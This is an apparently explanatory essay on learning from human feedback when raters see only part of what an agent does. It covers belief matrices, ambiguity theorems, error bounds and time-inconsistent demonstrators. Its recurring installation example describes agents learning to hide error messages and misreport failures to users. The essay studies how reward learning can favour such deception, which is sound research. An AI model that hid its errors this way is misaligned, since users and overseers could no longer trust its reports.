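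Standard RLHF uses one reward model to score many policies, and the human beliefs behind that model stay fixed while the policy changes. If those beliefs instead changed with every policy under consideration, then by Proposition D.1 J_obs would equal J for all of them, and RLHF would be safe.

### A policy that keeps changing

A changing policy causes problems even when raters see everything. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model fitted to the initial policy's outputs. After the first training step, the policy produces a different mix of outputs, and the reward model is generally no longer the best fit to them, even with unlimited data. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) adds that answers become closer in quality as the policy improves, so an evaluator trained on earlier answers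 may be worse at separating them. It proposes updating the evaluator along with the policy.

Updating the reward model is not enough if the rater's beliefs stay the same. A user whose suspicion remains at 1/3 would answer new comparisons the same way as the old ones, and the learner would infer the same observation return.

Suppose instead that the user always knows the current policy, and that the learner uses only their latest answers. Once the agent mostly hides errors, the user's suspicion is close to 1 and an open installation scores higher than hiding. But as hiding becomes rare, a silent log again becomes weak evidence of it, and hiding scores higher. With r = 1 and a success rate of 1/2, the two score equally when the agent hides ten times as often as it stops. If it stops in 1% of episodes because it is still exploring, hiding scores higher until the agent hides in 10% of episodes.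 So while exploration continues, even a perfectly informed user could only limit hiding, and delays in updating could make the rate of hiding swing above and below that level.

Raters may also have to think about the policy that training will produce. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that the value of an action depends on how well the trained agent will act afterwards, and that agent may be far from optimal. A rater would then need one policy in mind to judge what the agent did and possibly another to judge what would follow.

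### When no answer would train the right policy

A person who understood all this might try to give whatever answers would lead to the right policy, even dishonest ones. Lang and colleagues' Example D.4 shows that sometimes no such answers exist.

In a domestic version of the example, a robot can leave a kitchen dirty, wipe it or disinfect it. A wiped kitchen and a disinfected one look the same. Disinfecting takes longer, and in 10% of attempts the robot runs out of time and leaves the kitchen dirty. If a dirty kitchen is worth 0, a wiped one 1 and a disinfected one 2, the robot should try to disinfect, which is worth 1.8 on average.

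The owner's answers do not distinguish between the two clean-looking kitchens, so the learner gives both the same score. If that score is higher than the dirty kitchen's, the best policy is to wipe, because wiping always makes the kitchen look clean and disinfecting does so only 90% of the time. If it is lower, the best policy is to leave the kitchen dirty. If the scores are equal, the learner has no reason to choose one option over another. The argument requires only that the owner's answers depend on nothing except what they see, so it holds whatever the owner believes and whether or not they are Boltzmann-rational. An owner who also knew which policy had cleaned each kitchen could rate two identical-looking kitchens differently, and the learner could then tell that disinfecting was worth more.

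## What can be inferred when the human's beliefs are known exactly

So far the learner has treated each answer as a judgement of what the agent actually did. If it instead knows the human's belief matrix **B** and the number β exactly, knows what the human observed, and has unlimited answers, it can treat each answer as a judgement of what the human believed had happened. Lang and colleagues work out how much this reveals about the return function. In some environments it reveals everything the learner needs, but in others very different return functions would produce exactly the same answers.

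### A matrix with two rows

The owner with headphones can see whether the cup arrives but cannot hear which route the robot took. If they think the two routes equally likely, their belief matrix has two rows:

| What the owner sees | Hallway | Rug | Charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup arrives | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| No cup | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The true returns are 9, 6 and 0, so the owner expects 7.5 when the cup arrives and 0 when it doesn't. A learner given the matrix can recover this gap from the owner's answers. The gap shows that the two routes are on average 7.5 better than the charger, but not how they compare with each other. Returns of 4, 11 and 0 fit the answers just as well, and under those the robot should always cross the rug.

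The **kernel** of a matrix is the set of inputs that it turns into zeros. Here the inputs are changes to the three returns. The kernel contains every change of the form (x, −x, 0), which raises one route's return by as much as it lowers the other's. Such a change doesn't affect the owner's expected returns, so their answers stay the same.

Some changes in the kernel may be impossible, because returns are sums of state rewards, and trajectories that share states have linked returns. Let **Γ** be the matrix that turns the rewards of states into the returns of trajectories. Its **image** is the set of return functions that some reward function can produce. In the cup example, each trajectory visits a state that the others do not, so the image contains every combination of returns for the three trajectories. In other environments, the image excludes many return functions.

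### What the answers determine

Theorem 5.2 in the paper combines the two ideas. A return function G̃ fits all of the human's answers if and only if

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker\mathbf B\cap\operatorname{im}\mathbf\Gamma$$

where c is a constant. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of the kernel and the image the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the answers determine the return function up to a constant, just as they would if the human saw everything.

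To prove this, suppose that G̃ and G lead to the same choice probabilities. As in the fully observed case, the gap in expected return between any two observations must then be the same under both, so **B**G̃ and **B**G differ by the same number c at every observation. Each row of **B** sums to 1, so a constant return of c has an expected return of c at every observation, and therefore **B**(G̃ − G − c) = 0. This puts G̃ − G − c in the kernel. It is also in the image, because G̃ and G both come from reward functions and a constant return comes from giving every state the same reward. Conversely, adding a member of the kernel does not change **B**G, and adding a constant does not change any gap, so the choice probabilities stay the same.

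The proof does not require the human to be Bayesian. As before, the constant c does not change which policy is best, but a non-zero G' can.

### How the learner can separate things that look alike

The NumPy example shows the image at work. Only one log in it is ambiguous, the one that ends after the Python installation. The agent then either skipped NumPy or installed it silently. From this log alone, the learner knows only a weighted average of the two returns. But it can work out the return from skipping using three trajectories that the user always recognises:

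$$G(\text{Python, skip})=G(\text{Python, NumPy fails})-G(\text{NumPy fails without Python})+G(\text{stop at once})$$

The equation holds because both sides add up the same state rewards. Given the return from skipping, the learner can solve for the return from a silent success. The ambiguity is therefore zero, even though the kernel is nonzero.

The CUDA example has no such way out. An open success and a hidden success produce the same log, and each is a state that appears in no other trajectory. The user from earlier, who saw a success message and gave an open installation a probability of 3/4, reveals only that

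$$\tfrac34\,G(\text{open success})+\tfrac14\,G(\text{hidden success})=11$$

The true value of a success is 11 for both open and hidden installations, but 8 for open and 20 for hidden would also fit. With those values, r = 1 and a success rate of 1/2, the learner would assign hidden installations an average value of 7.5 and open ones 2, when the true averages are 3 and 3.5. A learner given the user's exact beliefs could therefore still train the agent to hide errors.

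Noisy observations can be more useful than deterministic ones. An owner without headphones, who sometimes hears wheels, expects 6.75 after silence and 8.625 after wheels. The probability they give to the hallway is 0.625 higher after wheels, so the hallway must be worth 1.875/0.625 = 3 more than the rug, which is correct. If observations are deterministic and two trajectories look the same, the matrix has fewer rows than columns, so its kernel contains a nonzero vector. With noise, there can be as many possible observations as trajectories, each mixing the trajectories in different proportions.

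Lang and colleagues prove that in such cases a Bayesian whose prior allows every trajectory has a belief matrix with a zero kernel, provided the matrix of observation probabilities is invertible. The learner then doesn't need to know what the owner heard on each occasion. If it knows the routes and how often each is silent, it can work out the answers the owner gives after each sound. A different pattern of sounds for every route isn't enough, because the kernel would no longer be zero if a third route made each sound with a probability halfway between those of the other two.

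Timing can also help the learner determine rewards. In one of the paper's examples, the human knows the agent's policy but cannot distinguish two hidden states, and the agent tends to stay longer in one of them. Suppose the human gives the two states probabilities of 80% and 20% after a short absence, and 50% each after a long one. A change of x to the first state's reward and y to the second's would go unnoticed only if 0.8x + 0.2y = 0 and x + y = 0. Then x and y must both be zero, so the learner can determine both rewards.

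### How the policy prior sets the direction of the ambiguity

For a Bayesian human with deterministic observations, Lang and colleagues describe the kernel exactly in their Proposition C.25. A change G' is in the kernel if and only if, for every observation o⃗,

$$\sum_{\vec s:\;O(\vec s)=\vec o}B(\vec s)\,G'(\vec s)=0$$

Here B(s⃗) is the prior probability of the trajectory, averaged over policies, because a deterministic observation rules out every trajectory that would have looked different and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

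If k trajectories look the same, their returns can change in k − 1 independent ways with the equation still holding. The number of ways depends on what the human can see, and the direction of the changes depends on the policy prior. If the owner thinks both routes are equally likely, adding 1 to the hallway's return is offset by subtracting 1 from the rug's. If the owner is certain that the robot follows the careful policy, and so gives the hallway a probability of 80% and the rug 20%, adding 1 to the hallway's return is offset by subtracting 4 from the rug's. The less likely the human thinks a trajectory is, the more its return can change without much effect on their answers.

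Changing the policy prior rotates the kernel but does not affect the image, so whether the two overlap can depend on the prior.

Lang and colleagues' Example D.6 is a case where it does. The example reuses the earlier agent, which starts in a or b, two states that look the same, and can go from a to c directly or through b. The agent can also start in c and stay there. An episode lasts three states, so the possible trajectories are abc, acc, bcc and ccc, and only acc and bcc look the same.

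Let p_a and p_b be the probabilities of starting in a and b. Let λ̄ be the probability, averaged over the policy prior, that an agent in a goes directly to c. The human then assigns prior probability λ̄p_a to acc and p_b to bcc.

Now look for a change R' to the rewards that would leave every answer the same, ignoring constants. The human always recognises ccc, so R'(c) = 0. They also recognise abc, so R'(a) + γR'(b) = 0. For the two trajectories that look the same, Proposition C.25 requires p_b R'(b) + λ̄p_a R'(a) = 0. Substituting for R'(a) gives

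$$\big(p_b-\gamma\bar\lambda p_a\big)\,R'(b)=0$$

If the bracket is not zero, R'(b) must be, and the answers determine the return function. Inference fails only when p_b = γλ̄p_a.

With γ = 0.9, λ̄ = 0.5 and p_a = 0.5, it fails at p_b = 0.225. Suppose the true rewards of a, b and c are 0, 1 and 0. Rewards of 1.8, −1 and 0 would then produce the same answers, even though the agent should go through b under the true rewards and avoid it under the others.

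Only the mean of the prior matters here. The learner can infer the same amount from someone who is certain that the agent tosses a coin in a to decide whether to go directly to c as from someone who thinks the agent either always or never goes directly to c, with a 50% probability for each.

An exact equality like this would be a coincidence, but a near equality also makes the returns hard to infer. If λ̄ is 0.51, the answers determine the returns in principle, but with β = 1 the human would prefer the ambiguous observation to the trajectory through b 39.4% of the time under the true rewards and 39.8% under the others. The learner would need tens of thousands of comparisons to tell the two sets of rewards apart, and a small error in the beliefs it assumes the human has could mislead it.

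### Trajectories that the human thinks impossible

Suppose the owner with headphones is certain that the robot always takes the hallway. The first row of their matrix becomes (1, 0, 0). The learner can now determine that the hallway is worth 9 more than the charger, but the rug's return could be anything, because even if the robot crosses the rug in every clip, the owner is always judging a trip through the hallway. In Proposition C.25, the change in the rug's return is multiplied by a prior probability of zero, so the equation doesn't limit it.

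Giving a policy zero probability has this effect only when every policy the owner considers possible avoids the rug. An owner who rules out the hasty policy but thinks the careful one possible still expects the robot to cross the rug sometimes.

Even then, other trajectories may provide the missing information. In Example D.6, if the human rules out every policy that goes directly from a to c, then λ̄ = 0, and the answers determine the return function as long as p_b is above zero. The human interprets the ambiguous observation as a start in b, which reveals the reward of b. The trajectory abc then reveals the reward of a, and the learner can calculate the return of acc even though the human thinks that trajectory is impossible.

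In the NumPy example, the learner can still calculate the return from skipping with the equation above if the user is certain that silence means success, but if the user is certain that silence means the agent skipped NumPy, the learner cannot infer the value of a silent success from their answers.

Lang and Forré give a similar example, in which a reviewer fails to notice a security hole in some code. If the reviewer never believes that any of the code they see has a hole, their feedback is consistent with a return function that rewards holes. Adding one piece of code in which they do notice a hole is enough to fix this, even if they still miss the first hole, because the learner's model of their beliefs includes the fact that they missed it.

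If the human gives zero probability to every trajectory that could have produced an observation, Bayes' rule again divides zero by zero. The belief matrix then has no row for that observation, and the learner cannot apply Theorem 5.2 until it knows what the human would believe after seeing it.

### A learner that uses the belief matrix

Using the belief matrix in RLHF requires only one change to the reward model's training. The learner still adjusts the rewards until they predict the human's choices, but it computes each prediction from the returns the human would expect, **BΓ**R, instead of the true returns. Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the rewards that minimise the prediction error are exactly those that Theorem 5.2 allows, so more training cannot narrow them down further.

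They compared this learner with the standard one in the simulation described earlier, on both installation examples with r = 1. Both learners received the synthetic user's exact choice probabilities, so neither was short of data. Over ten training runs, each learner settled on the same policy every time:

| Setting | Best action | Standard learner | Belief-aware learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works 50% of the time, suspicion 0.5 | Install openly | Hides errors | Hides errors |
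| CUDA works 10% of the time, suspicion 0.9 | Stop | Installs openly | Stops |
| NumPy works 50% of the time, user 90% sure that silence means success | Install with default log | Skips NumPy | Installs with default log |
| NumPy works 50% of the time, user 10% sure that silence means success | Install with default log | Installs with long log | Installs with default log |

The belief-aware learner found the best policy in three of the four settings, and the standard learner found it in none. The theory predicts the two NumPy successes, because that example has no ambiguity.

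Both CUDA settings are ambiguous because the learner cannot distinguish open successes from hidden ones. In the first setting, it learned rewards that fit the answers but favour hiding. In the second, it still found the best policy, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. The agreement of all ten runs isn't evidence against luck, because they used the same training procedure, which may favour the same rewards each time.

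Setting the user's two suspicions equal adds a second ambiguity. An empty log and a log that ends with the driver then mix stopping and hidden failure in the same proportions, so the learner can raise the value of hidden failures, lower the value of stopping, and still satisfy the equations. With the earlier Bayesian user, whose suspicions were 1/2 and 1/3, the two mixtures would have differed, and the learner could have worked out both values.

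The experiment confirms the mathematics for a human who behaves exactly as the learner assumes, but it is not evidence about how well the method would work with real people.

### When ignoring beliefs works better

A learner with a correct belief matrix can do worse than the standard learner. In Lang and colleagues' Example C.29, an agent chooses among a, b and c. The human cannot tell a from b, which are equally good, but can recognise c, which is better. Suppose a and b are worth 1 each, c is worth 2, and the human thinks a and b are equally likely. The standard learner infers values of 1, 1 and 2 and correctly chooses c. The belief-aware learner can infer only that a and b average 1 and that c is worth 2. Values of 5, −3 and 2 fit the human's answers equally well, and a learner that settled on them would choose a.

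The standard learner assumes that options which look the same to the human are equally good. That assumption happens to be true here, though it is usually false. The belief-aware learner drops it without replacing it. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for learners that favour safe return functions among those that fit the data, or that act cautiously when the data don't show which of these is correct.

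One cautious rule is to choose the policy with the highest guaranteed return across all possibilities that fit the answers. In Example C.29, this rule selects c, because a or b alone could be arbitrarily bad and an even mixture of them has a guaranteed return of only 1.

In the CUDA example, the same rule would oddly lead the agent to hide errors in exactly a quarter of its installations, only because the Bayesian user had expected three open installations for every hidden one. Installing openly every time has no guaranteed return, because an open success might be worth very little and a hidden one a great deal. With the three-to-one mix, these unknown amounts cancel, and the agent is sure of 3.375 on average when r = 1 and the success rate is 1/2. This is close to the true optimum of 3.5 and much better than the 1 it would get by stopping.

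## What happens when the assumed beliefs are wrong

A learner that uses a belief matrix has to estimate the probability a person gives to every trajectory after every observation, and the estimate will be wrong to some degree. The harm depends on the size of the error and on how strongly the person's answers reflect the returns. A small error does little harm when the answers strongly reflect the returns. In the installation example, though, a learner that misjudges the user's prior odds by a factor of two can learn to hide errors.

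### A bound for small errors

Lang and colleagues deal with small errors in their Theorem 5.4, which their appendix states in full as Theorem C.23. Let **B** be the person's true belief matrix and **B** + **Δ** the matrix that the learner assumes. From the person's answers, the learner knows the return they expect after each observation, **B**G. It then infers the return function G̃ for which (**B** + **Δ**)G̃ comes closest to **B**G. If the true matrix leaves no ambiguity and **Δ** is small enough, then

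$$\|\tilde G-G\|\;\le\;\rho\,\|G\|\,Q(X,Y),\qquad Q(X,Y)=XY\,(12XY^2+1)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ‖G̃ − G‖ is the overall error in the inferred returns, which is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all trajectories. ‖G‖ measures the size of the true returns in the same way.
- ρ is an upper limit on the norm of **Δ**. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector.
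- Y is the norm of **B**, counting only return functions that some reward function can produce.
- X is 1/m², where m is the smallest factor by which **B** scales any of those return functions.

The bound is proportional to ρ, so halving the limit on the error in the matrix halves the limit on the error in the returns. It is also proportional to ‖G‖, because the same error in the matrix can cause a larger error in the returns when the returns are larger.

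The factor X can make the bound very large. If m were zero, some change in the returns would have no effect on what the person expects, which is the ambiguity that the theorem rules out. If m is only slightly above zero, the matrix is nearly singular, and some change in the returns has only a tiny effect on the answers. The learner has to magnify that effect to infer the returns, which also magnifies any error in the matrix. For small m, the main term of Q is 12Y³/m⁴, so halving m makes it 16 times larger.

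These powers come from the way the learner undoes the matrix. With the true matrix, restricted to return functions that some reward function can produce, the least-squares formula

$$G=(\mathbf B^{T}\mathbf B)^{-1}\mathbf B^{T}(\mathbf B G)$$

recovers the returns exactly. An error of size ρ in **B** changes **B**ᵀ**B** by at most ρ(2Y + ρ). Lang and colleagues then use a theorem by El Ghaoui on inverting uncertain matrices to limit the change in the inverse.

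The error is small enough for the theorem if ρ is at most Y and also at most

$$\sqrt{Y^2+m^2/2}-Y$$

For small m, the second limit is about m²/(4Y), so a nearly singular matrix also tolerates less error. Within these limits, the learner's own matrix also has no ambiguity.

The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons, a known choice rule and a learner with access to what the person observed. With limited data, a nearly singular matrix would also magnify the noise in the answers. A wrong β would only rescale all the returns, leaving the best policy unchanged, but other mistakes about the choice rule can change that policy. The theorem's hypothetical learner fits the expected returns directly, while the learner in Lang and colleagues' simulations fits choice probabilities. The two can disagree when no return function fits the answers exactly.

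A policy's average return is an average over trajectories, so the learner's error about it cannot exceed ‖G̃ − G‖. The policy the learner chooses is therefore worse than the best one by at most twice the bound. This guarantee is weak in large environments, because ‖G‖ grows with the number of trajectories. With a million trajectories, each worth 1 or −1, ‖G‖ is 1,000, but no policy has an average return above 1.

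### A small error with two actions

Lang and colleagues' Example C.30 is simple enough to compare the bound with the actual error. An agent chooses between action a, worth −1, and action b, worth 2. The person sees a signal that indicates the correct action two-thirds of the time, and beforehand they think the actions equally likely. Their belief matrix is

$$\mathbf B=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&1/3\\1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf B^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

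They expect a return of 0 after the signal for a and 1 after the signal for b. Multiplying these expectations by the inverse matrix gives the true returns of −1 and 2.

For a square, invertible matrix, Lang and colleagues' Remark C.24 gives a simpler bound:

$$2\,\rho\,\|\mathbf B\|\,\|G\|\,\|\mathbf B^{-1}\|^2,\qquad \text{provided that}\quad \rho\le\frac{1}{2\|\mathbf B^{-1}\|}$$

Here ‖**B**‖ is 1, ‖**B**⁻¹‖ is 3 and ‖G‖ is √5, or about 2.24, so the bound is about 40ρ.

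Suppose the learner's entries are each off by 0.01, which makes them about 0.677 and 0.323. This error has a norm of 0.02, well within the limit of 1/6. The learner infers returns of about −0.915 and 1.915. Each is off by 0.085, for an overall error of 0.12, compared with the bound of 0.80. The bound still guarantees the right choice, because it limits the loss to about 1.6 and choosing *a* would lose 3.

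The general theorem is much looser. With X = 9 and Y = 1, Q is 981, so the same matrix error allows an error of about 44 in the returns, nearly twenty times the size of the returns. The theorem shows that the error in the returns shrinks to zero as the matrix error does, but it gives a poor estimate of its size.

In this example, the exact effect is easy to work out. Let p be the probability that the person gives to the action the signal indicates, and p̂ the probability that the learner assumes they give it. Then

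$$\text{inferred gap between the actions}=\text{true gap}\times\frac{2p-1}{2\hat p-1}$$

A learner that overestimates how certain a person is about what happened will infer a smaller difference in value between the actions, because it will treat the person's mild preference as evidence that the actions are almost equally good.

### When the answers carry little information

Suppose p is 0.51, so the signal is almost useless. The person's expectations after the two signals then differ by 0.06. A learner that assumes p is 0.52 infers a gap of 1.5, half the true gap of 3. A learner that assumes 0.50 cannot infer anything, and one that assumes 0.49 infers a gap of −3 and chooses the wrong action. The simpler bound covers none of these cases, because it allows an error of at most 0.005 in each entry.

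A policy prior can leave a learner just as close to this kind of failure. In the earlier example with two starting states that look the same, inference failed if the person thought an agent in a skips b and goes directly to c exactly half the time. Suppose the rewards of a, b and c are again 0, 1 and 0, but the person thinks the agent skips b 51% of the time. A learner that assumes 52% infers a reward of 0.74 for b and still sends the agent through it. A learner that assumes 49% infers −0.04 for b and 0.94 for a, so its agent avoids b, the only state with any value.

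### A large error in the installation example

Lang and colleagues' simulations give the learner either the exact belief matrix or none, so they do not test a wrong matrix. The following calculation uses their rewards but is not from their work.

Even a correct matrix leaves some ambiguity in the installation example. To separate that ambiguity from the effect of wrong beliefs, suppose the learner is given that a successful installation is worth the same whether or not the agent hides errors, and that stopping after the driver is worth 5 more than an open failure. The second fact could come from a few episodes that the user watched in full. If resting is worth 0, then stopping after the driver is worth 1 and an open failure −4, as before. The learner has to infer only the return from a hidden failure.

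Let D be the penalty for a hidden failure compared with stopping. Its true value is 5 + r. A user with suspicion q expects a return of 1 − qD from a silent log. A learner that assumes suspicion q̂ chooses a penalty D̂ that gives the same expected return, so

$$\hat D=\frac{q}{\hat q}\,(5+r)$$

The learner infers a penalty equal to the true penalty multiplied by the true suspicion and divided by the assumed suspicion. If it overestimates how strongly the user suspected a hidden failure, it concludes from their moderate dislike of the silent log that they don't mind hidden failures much, and it becomes more willing to hide errors.

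An open failure is 5 worse than stopping. When installations succeed half the time, the learner chooses to hide errors if D̂ is below 5, which means

$$\frac{\hat q}{q}>1+\frac r5$$

With r = 1, the learner hides errors if it overstates the user's suspicion by more than 20%. Suppose the user thinks hiding and stopping are equally likely, which gives a suspicion of 1/3, but the learner assumes the user thinks hiding is twice as likely as stopping. The learner then assumes a suspicion of 1/2 and infers a penalty of 4 instead of the true 6. It values a hidden failure at −3 and an open one at −4, so it hides errors. The same happens whenever the assumed odds of hiding to stopping are above 4 to 3.

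The margin for error is wider when r is larger. At r = 5, the learner has to overstate suspicion by more than a factor of two before it hides errors. The average loss from hiding is also larger, at r/2. A lower success rate widens the margin too. If installations succeed only 10% of the time and r = 1, the agent should stop, and the learner switches to hiding only if it overstates suspicion by more than a factor of 5.4.

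When the user hardly suspects anything, very small errors in the assumed belief matter. Suppose the user expects two hidden installations for every hundred times the agent stops, and the learner assumes two and a half. Both suspicions are close to 1%, but the assumed one is about 25% higher, so with r = 1 and a success rate of one half the learner hides errors. This is the near-singular case again, because a silent log gives almost no information about how much the user minds hidden failures.

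Understating suspicion is harmless in this example because the learner then overestimates the penalty for hiding and chooses the open installation, which is the best policy anyway. The error is harmless only because hiding is never the best policy here. If the user preferred not to see error messages (r = −1), hiding would be best, and a learner that understated suspicion by more than 20% would install openly.

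A learner that ignores the user's beliefs infers the same value for a hidden failure as one that assumes a suspicion of 1. Both infer 1 − q(5 + r), so the earlier threshold of 5/(5 + r) applies to both. The standard learner also assigns this value to stopping, whereas the learner here has the correct value for stopping.

With r = 1 and a true suspicion of 1/3, a hidden failure is worth −5. The standard learner infers −1, and a learner that assumes a suspicion of 1/2 infers −3. The second estimate is closer to the truth, but both learners choose policies that hide errors. A learner that assumes a suspicion of 1/10 infers −19, which is much further from the truth, but it chooses the right policy. A more accurate return function therefore does not always lead to a better policy, unless it is accurate enough to get the close decisions right.

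### Four ways to misjudge a person's beliefs

A Bayesian user's suspicion depends on which policies they consider, how likely they think each one is, how they think the environment works, and how they update on the log. The learner can be wrong about any of these. In the following cases, r = 1, installations really fail half the time, and the learner has the same background knowledge as before:

| What the learner gets wrong | True suspicion | Assumed suspicion | Inferred return of a hidden failure | Learned policy |
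|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weights: the user thinks hiding as likely as stopping, but the learner assumes twice as likely | 1/3 | 1/2 | −3 | Hide errors |
| Missing policy: hiding has never occurred to the user, but the learner assumes they think it as likely as stopping | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | Hide errors |
| Environment: the user thinks 10% of installations fail, but the learner assumes they think half do | 1/11 | 1/3 | −0.6 | Hide errors |
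| Updating rule: the user forgets that a hidden installation could have succeeded and left a message, but the learner assumes they apply Bayes' rule | 1/2 | 1/3 | −8 | Install openly |

Theorem 5.4 applies to an error from any of these sources if the true matrix leaves no ambiguity and the learner's matrix is close enough to it.

The theorem covers wrong prior weights if they change the matrix only slightly, but a small change in the weights can change a row a great deal. For example, the earlier user gives stopping and hiding 1% each and has a suspicion of 1/3. A learner that assumes the user gives stopping 0.5% and hiding 1.5% would assume a suspicion of 0.6. The difference is this large because silent logs are rare under this prior, so their row depends on the ratio of two small numbers.

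The theorem often does not apply when a policy is missing from the user's beliefs or from the learner's model of them. If the user gives hiding zero probability, the true matrix may be ambiguous. If the learner leaves out a policy that the user considers, the learner's matrix may be ambiguous. The error is then too large for the theorem, because every matrix within the theorem's error limits is unambiguous. The theorem also does not apply if a missing policy leaves either matrix without a row for some observation.

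A poor fit can sometimes show that a policy is missing from the learner's model. In the installation example, a learner that leaves out hiding predicts that the user will value a silent log at 1, but a user with a suspicion of 1/3 values it at −1. The model can't account for this difference, which is a sign that something in it is wrong.

The theorem covers small mistakes by the learner about how the person thinks the environment works or how it produces what they see. Larger mistakes can hide a preference completely. For example, if the cup robot's owner wrongly thinks both routes are equally noisy, they expect a return of 7.5 from every delivery. A learner that assumes the owner knows the true noise levels concludes that the owner values the two routes equally. The theorem also does not cover a learner that is wrong about what the person saw, because **Δ** represents only errors about beliefs.

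**A wrong updating rule.** The theorem does not require the person to be Bayesian. They could, for instance, always assume that the most likely trajectory happened, which would make their matrix all zeros and ones. If the learner assumed Bayesian beliefs, its matrix might be too far from the person's for the bound to hold, but the theorem would still apply to a learner whose matrix was close. The theorem does not apply to someone whose matrix changes from clip to clip, or to someone who judges each log by the worst thing that could have happened, because that judgement is not an average of returns.

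### Errors that build up over an episode

A wrong model of the environment can distort the learner's beliefs at every step. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* analyses how these errors accumulate, without assuming unlimited data. In its setting, raters choose according to the beliefs an ideal Bayesian would have under the true model, while the learner calculates beliefs from an estimated model. Both calculations use the correct initial-state probabilities and the agent's known actions, so neither needs a policy prior.

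The first result limits the expected distance between the two beliefs about the current state. After t steps, it is at most

$$\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}\,c,\qquad \alpha=(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_O)$$

Here c is proportional to the errors in the learner's models of the environment and the observations. The number κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next states that can follow from two different current states after the same action, and κ_O is the smallest overlap between the observations that two states produce. If α is below 1, the influence of the past fades fast enough that old errors don't accumulate. For example, with κ_P = 0.8 and κ_O = 0.5, α is 0.5, and the expected distance stays below 2c however long the episode lasts.

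The condition on α is hard to meet. In the installation example, the command that installs the driver leads to one state when run at the start and to another when run after the agent has stopped. The two outcomes do not overlap, so κ_P is 0, α is at least 1, and the result does not apply. The paper acknowledges that the condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments.

The second result divides the limit on the reward error into three parts. The first comes from limited data and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The second comes from the learner's wrong beliefs, and the third from a regularisation term that keeps the calculation stable. More comparisons do not directly reduce the second and third parts, which grow with the square root of the belief error, so halving them requires cutting that error to about a quarter. Once the number of comparisons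 is much larger than one divided by the belief error, up to constants that depend on the problem, better beliefs improve the guarantee more than extra data does.

Like Theorem 5.4, this bound can be very loose, because one of its constants grows exponentially with the largest possible return. The paper reports that errors in a synthetic experiment behaved as the theory predicts, but it did not test real raters. The second result applies to beliefs from any source whose accuracy is known, so it could in principle cover a wrong policy prior, but someone would first have to work out how far that prior shifts the beliefs.

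Lang and Forré look for a more flexible belief model that can replace the true one without any error, instead of estimating the damage from an inexact one.

Both bounds assume simple reward models, with either a separate reward for each state or a weighted sum of known features. Dandekar and colleagues' theorem about raters' beliefs has a similar limitation. They point out that when states share parameters, as in a neural network, an error in beliefs about one state can spread to others.

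## Demonstrators who are wrong about their own options and future choices

Someone who demonstrates a task acts on beliefs about their own policies, not the AI's. They choose among the options that occur to them, based on a rough idea of where each would lead and how they expect to behave later. Standard methods leave these beliefs out. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that both inverse reinforcement learning and its counterpart in economics, dynamic discrete choice, assume that people choose whatever maximises their expected reward.

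### Planning around one's own future choices

Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their minds and take the $100. Hyperbolic discounting reproduces this pattern by dividing a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to them today, but a month ahead the larger sum is worth slightly more than the smaller one. The discount factor γ used so far cannot produce this switch.

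Evans and colleagues model two kinds of people who discount in this way. A naive person expects to keep to today's plan, while a sophisticated person foresees where they will abandon it. Both choose by the Boltzmann formula, and both value an action a in state s, at a delay of d steps, as

$$EU_{s,d}[a]=\frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd}+\mathbb E\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

Here U is the undiscounted reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the person expects to take there. The naive person predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1, as if their later self would weigh rewards from today's standpoint. The sophisticated person predicts it using a delay of zero, which is the delay they will actually use when they get there. The two models differ only in what the person believes about their own future policy.

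In Evans and colleagues' example, Alice and Beth are looking for lunch. A doughnut shop has a near branch and a far branch, and the short route to a vegetarian café passes the far one. Alice takes the short route but stops at the far branch. Beth takes a longer route and reaches the café.

The same tastes can lead to both paths, as in this example with illustrative numbers that are not from their paper. A doughnut is worth 6 on arrival and the café 15, with k = 1. The near branch is three steps away in another direction, the far branch is four steps away, and the café is six steps away by the short route or eight by the long one. At the start, the café is worth 15/7, or about 2.1, to Alice and the near branch 6/4, or 1.5, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the far branch, a doughnut is worth 6 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 5, so she goes in.

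Beth knows she would do the same, so she values the short route at only 6/5, or 1.2. She values the long route at 15/9, or about 1.7, which beats the near branch.

A learner that sees only the path can work backwards to the value of the café. The answer depends on the kind of planner it assumes:

| Assumed planner | Stops at the far branch | Takes the long route to the café | Goes straight to the near branch |
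|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, slightly prefers a short walk | Only by mistake | Only by mistake | Café worth less than about 6 |
| Naive | Café worth 10.5 to 18 | Only by mistake | Café worth less than 10.5 |
| Sophisticated | Only by mistake | Café worth 13.5 to 18 | Café worth less than 13.5 |

Evans and colleagues' own model behaves the same way. From Alice's path, it infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive and prefers the café to doughnuts, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnuts.

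The last column is the most worrying, because all three planners can take that path without making a mistake. Suppose the café is worth 13 to a sophisticated person. They go to the near branch because they don't trust themselves on the short route and the long one isn't worth the walk. A learner that assumes consistent planning then infers that the person prefers doughnuts, and nothing in the path reveals the error.

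Observing more episodes can help a model infer what a person prefers. Evans and colleagues gave their model three episodes in which the same person chose doughnuts twice and took the long route to the café once. The model assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café. A model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

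### How people explain the same paths

There were no true preferences to check these inferences against, so Evans and colleagues compared them with people's judgements. In one experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's path after two earlier episodes that suggested the walker liked the café. The participants gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it.

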